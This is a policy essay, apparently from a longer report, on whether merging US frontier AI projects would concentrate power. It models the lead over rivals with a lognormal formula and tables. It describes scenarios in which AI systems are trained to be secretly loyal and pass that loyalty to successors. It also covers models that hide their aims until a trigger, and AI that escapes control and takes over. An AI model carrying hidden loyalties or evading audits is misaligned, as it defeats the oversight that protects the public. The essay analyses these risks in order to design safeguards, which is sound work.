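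The time that AI developers say they need may also be longer than any lead a merger could provide. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Neither a seven-month lead nor an 11-month lead would give the United States that much time, even if it used all of it and reached AGI at the same time as China. A pause of one to two years would require either a much larger lead, which Anthropic hopes stricter chip controls could bring, or an agreement that China would slow down too.

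## Whether the change in lead would alter who holds power

Merging the US projects would change who holds power inside the United States much more than it would change the balance with China. The US lead over China would probably stay at about seven months. But the leading project's nearest independent rival is now about two months behind, and after a merger the nearest one left would be about seven months behind.

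### Removing rivals and lengthening the lead

Merging the US projects would concentrate power even if the lead over China stayed the same, because the merged project would have no close American rivals. The merger could concentrate power further by lengthening that lead.

A simple model can compare the two effects. Suppose an organisation escapes outside checks once its nearest independent rival is more than T months behind. The actual gap when AGI arrives is uncertain, so let it follow a lognormal distribution, in which the gap is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it. With a median of M months and a log-standard deviation of 0.6, the chance that the gap exceeds the threshold is:

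**chance = Φ(ln(M/T)/0.6)**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If M is 7 and T is 6, ln(7/6) is 0.154. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 0.26, and Φ(0.26) is 60%.

| Arrangement | Median gap to nearest rival | Chance it exceeds 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several US projects | 2 months | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| One project, merged six months before AGI | 5 months | 38% | 7% | 0.4% |
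| One project, lead over China unchanged | 7 months | 60% | 18% | 2% |
| One project, small gain in lead | 8.2 months | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| One project, most favourable two-year case | 11 months | 84% | 44% | 10% |

The thresholds and the spread are assumptions. Nobody knows how long a lead would need to be to put an organisation beyond anyone's control, or whether a lead measured in months could do it. A spread of 0.6 means a gap with a median of 7 months has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 4 and 13 months.

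With a six-month threshold, removing the American rivals raises the chance of unchecked power by 57 percentage points, from 3% to 60%. Lengthening the lead over China from 7 months to 11 adds another 24 points. With a 12-month threshold, removing rivals adds 18 points and the longer lead adds 26. The longer lead has the bigger effect once the threshold exceeds about ten months. If the merger adds only 1.2 months to the lead, removing rivals has the bigger effect until the threshold reaches about 30 months.

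The ranking at six months stays the same under large changes in the spread, but the ranking at 12 months doesn't. With a spread of 1.0 instead of 0.6, removing rivals adds 26 points at the 12-month threshold and the longer lead adds 17. With a spread of 0.3, removing rivals adds 4 points and the longer lead adds 35.

But eleven months is the best two-year case. If the lead stays about the same, nearly all of the added concentration comes from losing American rivals. Even a late merger that shortened the lead to five months would raise the chance of passing the six-month threshold from 3% to 38%. The lead over China would have to fall to two months for the leading project to be no freer of rivals than it is now.

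Lengthening the lead by other means has no such side effect. If stricter chip controls extended the US lead to 11 months while the companies stayed separate, the leading company would still be two months ahead of its nearest rival, and its chance of passing the six-month threshold would stay at 3%.

The lead needed to escape all checks depends on how fast AI is improving. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites co-author Tom Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. At that pace, a two-month lead would equal a year and a half of progress at today's speed. If two months were enough to escape all checks, the leading company would have an even chance of doing so without a merger, and a unified project would have a 98% chance. Forethought's later *An international project to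 develop AGI* says it now seems more likely than before that an explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted.

The model also treats a Chinese rival as equal to an American one, which understates the effect inside the United States. A Chinese project could limit what an American one does abroad, but it could not audit American systems or offer American customers and the US government an alternative.

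### What American rivals prevent

In their Forethought note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson list scrutiny by competitors among the checks that a merger would remove. Few people outside the frontier companies have the skill to notice misconduct in a frontier project, while competitors have both the skill and a reason to publicise it. Hadshar and Davidson also expect the public to get worse AI, because a unified project would have no American competitor pushing it to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. The project would then grow stronger while everyone else had weaker tools to resist it.

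A single project would probably also work more closely with the government. The president and other officials have limited time, so a single project would get more of their attention than each of several would. It could also gain access to money, intelligence and legal powers that a private company lacks. The government would find it harder to act as an independent check on a project it helped run.

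The most extreme danger is a coup. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who will follow orders, and if enough of them refuse an illegal order, they can stop it. Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that developers could train AI workers for "complete obedience", which would remove this check. A president could press for military robots that obey presidential orders over the law when the two conflict. Replacing part of the army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army could not intervene.

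Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. Forethought's coup report describes a scenario in which the head of an AI project replaces human researchers with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. The armed forces eventually buy these systems and test them carefully, but the systems behave well until he orders the coup.

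Rival developers could interrupt this at several points. An auditor needs AI about as good as the system it examines, and a unified project might be the only organisation with such AI. It would then have to audit itself, using systems that might share the hidden loyalty. Several projects could check one another's models, and the government could have one developer's AI monitor another's in sensitive work. The armed forces could also buy from more than one supplier, but the coup report points out that this protection fails if all the suppliers use AI from the same project, as they probably would after a merger.

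None of this has happened, and the argument depends on AI far more capable than today's. Researchers have built models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, but according to the coup report, such deception is still crude and easy to find, and inserting a secret loyalty into a major model unnoticed would currently be very difficult. The risk grows as AI takes over the research, because fewer people see how a model was made.

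Some critics object to a dominant project even if its leaders have good intentions. People usually behave well partly because they depend on others who can object, withdraw help or go elsewhere. Leaders who no longer needed anyone's cooperation would not face that pressure, and might behave worse as a result. Everyone else would also depend on the leaders' goodwill, which is a loss of freedom even if the leaders never abuse their power.

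### Concentration without a merger

Power could become concentrated even if the companies stayed separate. If one company pulled ahead until the median domestic gap was six months, its chance of passing the six-month threshold would be 50%. A merger that left the lead over China at seven months would then raise the chance of passing the threshold by only 10 percentage points, instead of 57. OpenAI and Anthropic hold a growing share of compute, which makes it less likely that many companies will stay near the frontier, though those two could remain close to each other.

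Power can also concentrate inside a company. Davidson told Gultasli that companies may prefer to use their best systems for their own research, and that the risk of cyberattacks gives companies and governments another reason to restrict access. Only a few hundred or a few thousand people might then control the most powerful AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on systems that companies use internally, warns that governments know little about what such systems can do, which would let plotters act secretly and quickly. It counts the AI system itself among the possible plotters. A company might also make a temporary lead permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that it could buy up scarce minerals or the best sites for power stations before others realised their value.

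A government project may be more accountable than a private one. Voters can replace a president and Congress can withhold money, but neither can normally dismiss the head of a private company. This is a good argument for public control of dangerous systems, but a weaker one for merging the projects, since the government can regulate several companies, and a merged project run by a private joint venture would not give voters much more say.

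As Forethought's note on world government argues, a private company is also less likely than a government project to become a world government in practice, because its own state has far more physical force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government-run project would combine the most capable AI with the army and police under one chain of command. Other countries could still resist it, but its own state would no longer be an outside check. Under a joint venture, the state would remain separate from the project but would depend on it for all of its advanced AI, so taking it over by force would be risky.

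Several companies are less of a check on power if the same people influence them all. The government stakes under discussion in 2026 would give one administration some influence over every lab. The heads of three companies could also agree to withhold the same models or support the same political candidate. The public's protection depends on each project's ability to refuse and expose the others, which a government could weaken without merging any projects.

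### Safety and the number of projects

Supporters of a single project also argue that every extra project is another chance to build an AI that escapes human control and takes over, and that such an AI would hold more concentrated power than any president. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing such an AI, three projects have a 14% chance of producing at least one. Competition might also push each project's risk above 5%, because companies would skip safety work to save time.

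However, the calculation assumes that one dangerous AI is enough to cause disaster, whatever the other projects do. If defence is easier than this assumption implies, a well-controlled AI from one company could help contain a badly controlled one from another. A project that solved the safety problem could also share its method, or show regulators that rivals had no excuse for failing to solve it. But trade secrets make sharing less likely, and attack may be easier than defence, so the argument for fewer projects gets stronger as AI becomes more able to cause irreversible harm.

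Companies can also compete on safety. Forethought notes that they have reasons to examine competitors' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers may prefer safer products too, but only if they can tell which ones are safer. Customers can't see a hidden loyalty or a well-concealed hostile aim, so competition is likely to help more with ordinary reliability than with these dangers.

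### Weighing a coup against a Chinese victory

If an authoritarian state used AGI to dominate the world, power would be highly concentrated too. Davidson considers it extremely important for democratic countries to develop advanced AI before authoritarian ones do, even though he and Hadshar tentatively oppose a merger. For them, the question is how much a merger would protect against China and how much risk it would create at home.

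*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely shared access is automatically safe. It adds that an argument that concentration would lead to catastrophe must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. The 57-point increase at the six-month threshold is therefore an increase in the opportunity to seize power, and most organisations with that opportunity might never use it.

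If one unchecked project in 20 seized power illegitimately, the merger would raise the chance of a seizure by about three percentage points. Assuming a domestic takeover and Chinese domination were equally bad, the merger would then have to reduce the chance of Chinese domination by three points to be worthwhile. If one unchecked project in five seized power, the required reduction would be 11 points. At the 12-month threshold, the required reductions are about one point in the first case and four in the second.

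A merger that leaves the lead unchanged is unlikely to achieve such a reduction through speed, but it might through security. In the earlier favourable case, a merger cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 25%. If one theft in ten led to Chinese domination, the merger would lower that risk by 2.5 percentage points, close to the break-even point with one seizure in 20. All of these odds are invented, and the benefit disappears if the government can protect several companies equally well. Someone who, like Aschenbrenner, thinks it can't could reasonably accept more risk at home than Hadshar and Davidson would.

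### A project that only pre-trains

Under the hybrid plan described earlier, a central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first large stage of training. At least half a dozen private companies could sell adapted versions of its models, but the project itself could not sell services to the public. Forethought suggests that a single project might also face limits on earning money, buying advertisements, investing in the media and lobbying politicians.

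This would keep most of the pooled compute in one place while preventing the project from charging the public monopoly prices or using the profits to gain influence. Customers could choose between suppliers, whose staff could notice some kinds of misconduct.

The main weakness is that the project would still need AI researchers for its own work, so it would keep in-house the ability to improve AI, which is the most useful one for creating hidden loyalties. Competition between the companies selling the models might not expose a hidden loyalty. Forethought's coup report warns that many differently adapted systems could all come from the same secretly loyal model, with a loyalty designed to survive later training. To find one, the companies would need access to the training data and the model's internals, as well as permission to sell the model.

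### Checks inside the project

The coup report also recommends that the legislature approve senior appointments and dismissals, and that the most dangerous decisions require the agreement of several officials. Separate teams would write the rules for the AI's behaviour, turn them into training data and train the model, so that no one person could control the whole process. Staff would store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places and regularly check the weights against it to detect tampering.

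Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a dissent channel in which a representative can argue a worker's case without revealing the worker's identity. A separate division would plan for attempts by insiders to seize power. She cites the CRITIC intelligence system as a model for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

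A fast channel to the White House would help if an engineer found a dangerous capability, but not if the president planned to misuse it. The coup report would therefore require the project to share information with legislators from every major party and with independent auditors, and ideally to accept oversight from allied countries. These outsiders would also need the power to act on a warning. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would have that power, because Congress would give it a veto over new models.

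### A duty to sell older weights

The head-start formula shows how tightly Forethought's weight-selling rule would limit the leader. The rule covers models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of the leader's best one, so with twelvefold annual growth the longest possible lead is:

**12 × ln(10)/ln(12) = 11 months**

That cap would keep the lead below a 12-month threshold but not a six-month one. It would have no effect today because the domestic gap is about two months. To hold the lead to two months, the leader would have to sell models trained with about two thirds of its best model's effective compute.

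A tighter rule would increase the risk from theft. China's best model is about seven months behind the American frontier, so China would gain little by stealing a model 11 months behind from a buyer. A model two months behind would be worth stealing, and each additional buyer would give China another place to steal it from. If AI research sped up tenfold, the tenfold rule would allow a lead of only about one month, but the leader's model could still have ten times the effective compute.

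The rule works better with several projects than with a unified one, because buyers need chips to improve the models they buy. If a unified project had taken over the other companies' compute, those companies could perhaps run an older model but could not train a competitive successor. Forethought suggests cheap online access to models almost as good as the best as another remedy. This would serve customers with few chips of their own, but the project could cut off access at any time, while it could not easily take back weights it had sold.

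### Why rules are easier to revoke than competition

In a competitive market, a company that withholds its best model may lose customers to a rival two months behind, whatever the law says. A unified project that broke a sharing rule would face an investigation or a court order from a state that depended on its AI. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a very powerful project would keep obeying such rules, and they haven't seen a convincing plan to ensure that it would.

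The damage would also be hard to undo. Congress could restore a repealed rule quickly, but restoring competition would mean dividing up the staff and chips and waiting for new companies to train models while the existing project kept advancing. A government that can merge the companies can also end competition, but a merger takes months and attracts attention, while officials can quietly weaken rules by delaying an audit or granting repeated exemptions.

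Forethought's coup report acknowledges that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many safeguards. It argues that safeguards would still help, because a leader cannot remove all of them alone and may never consider a coup without an obvious opportunity. On this view, safeguards are most useful if they are in place before the project becomes powerful.

An international project could make some of the limits physical. The plan in *An international project to develop AGI*, part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. These decisions include which company builds the AI and what rules the AI must follow,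 which under the plan should prevent loyalty to any one country or person. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and leaders of all the founding countries could use kill switches in the data centres.

Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than one democracy, because every member fears losing power to the others and will demand protection. It concedes that the United States might refuse to let foreign leaders shut down its data centres, so it suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. Half of the compute would be in the United States, and a model's weights must be in usable form while it runs, so an American government determined to break the agreement might try to seize the chips and the weights. Allies that make chips and chipmaking machines could then stop supplying the United States, but the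 chips already in its data centres would keep working.
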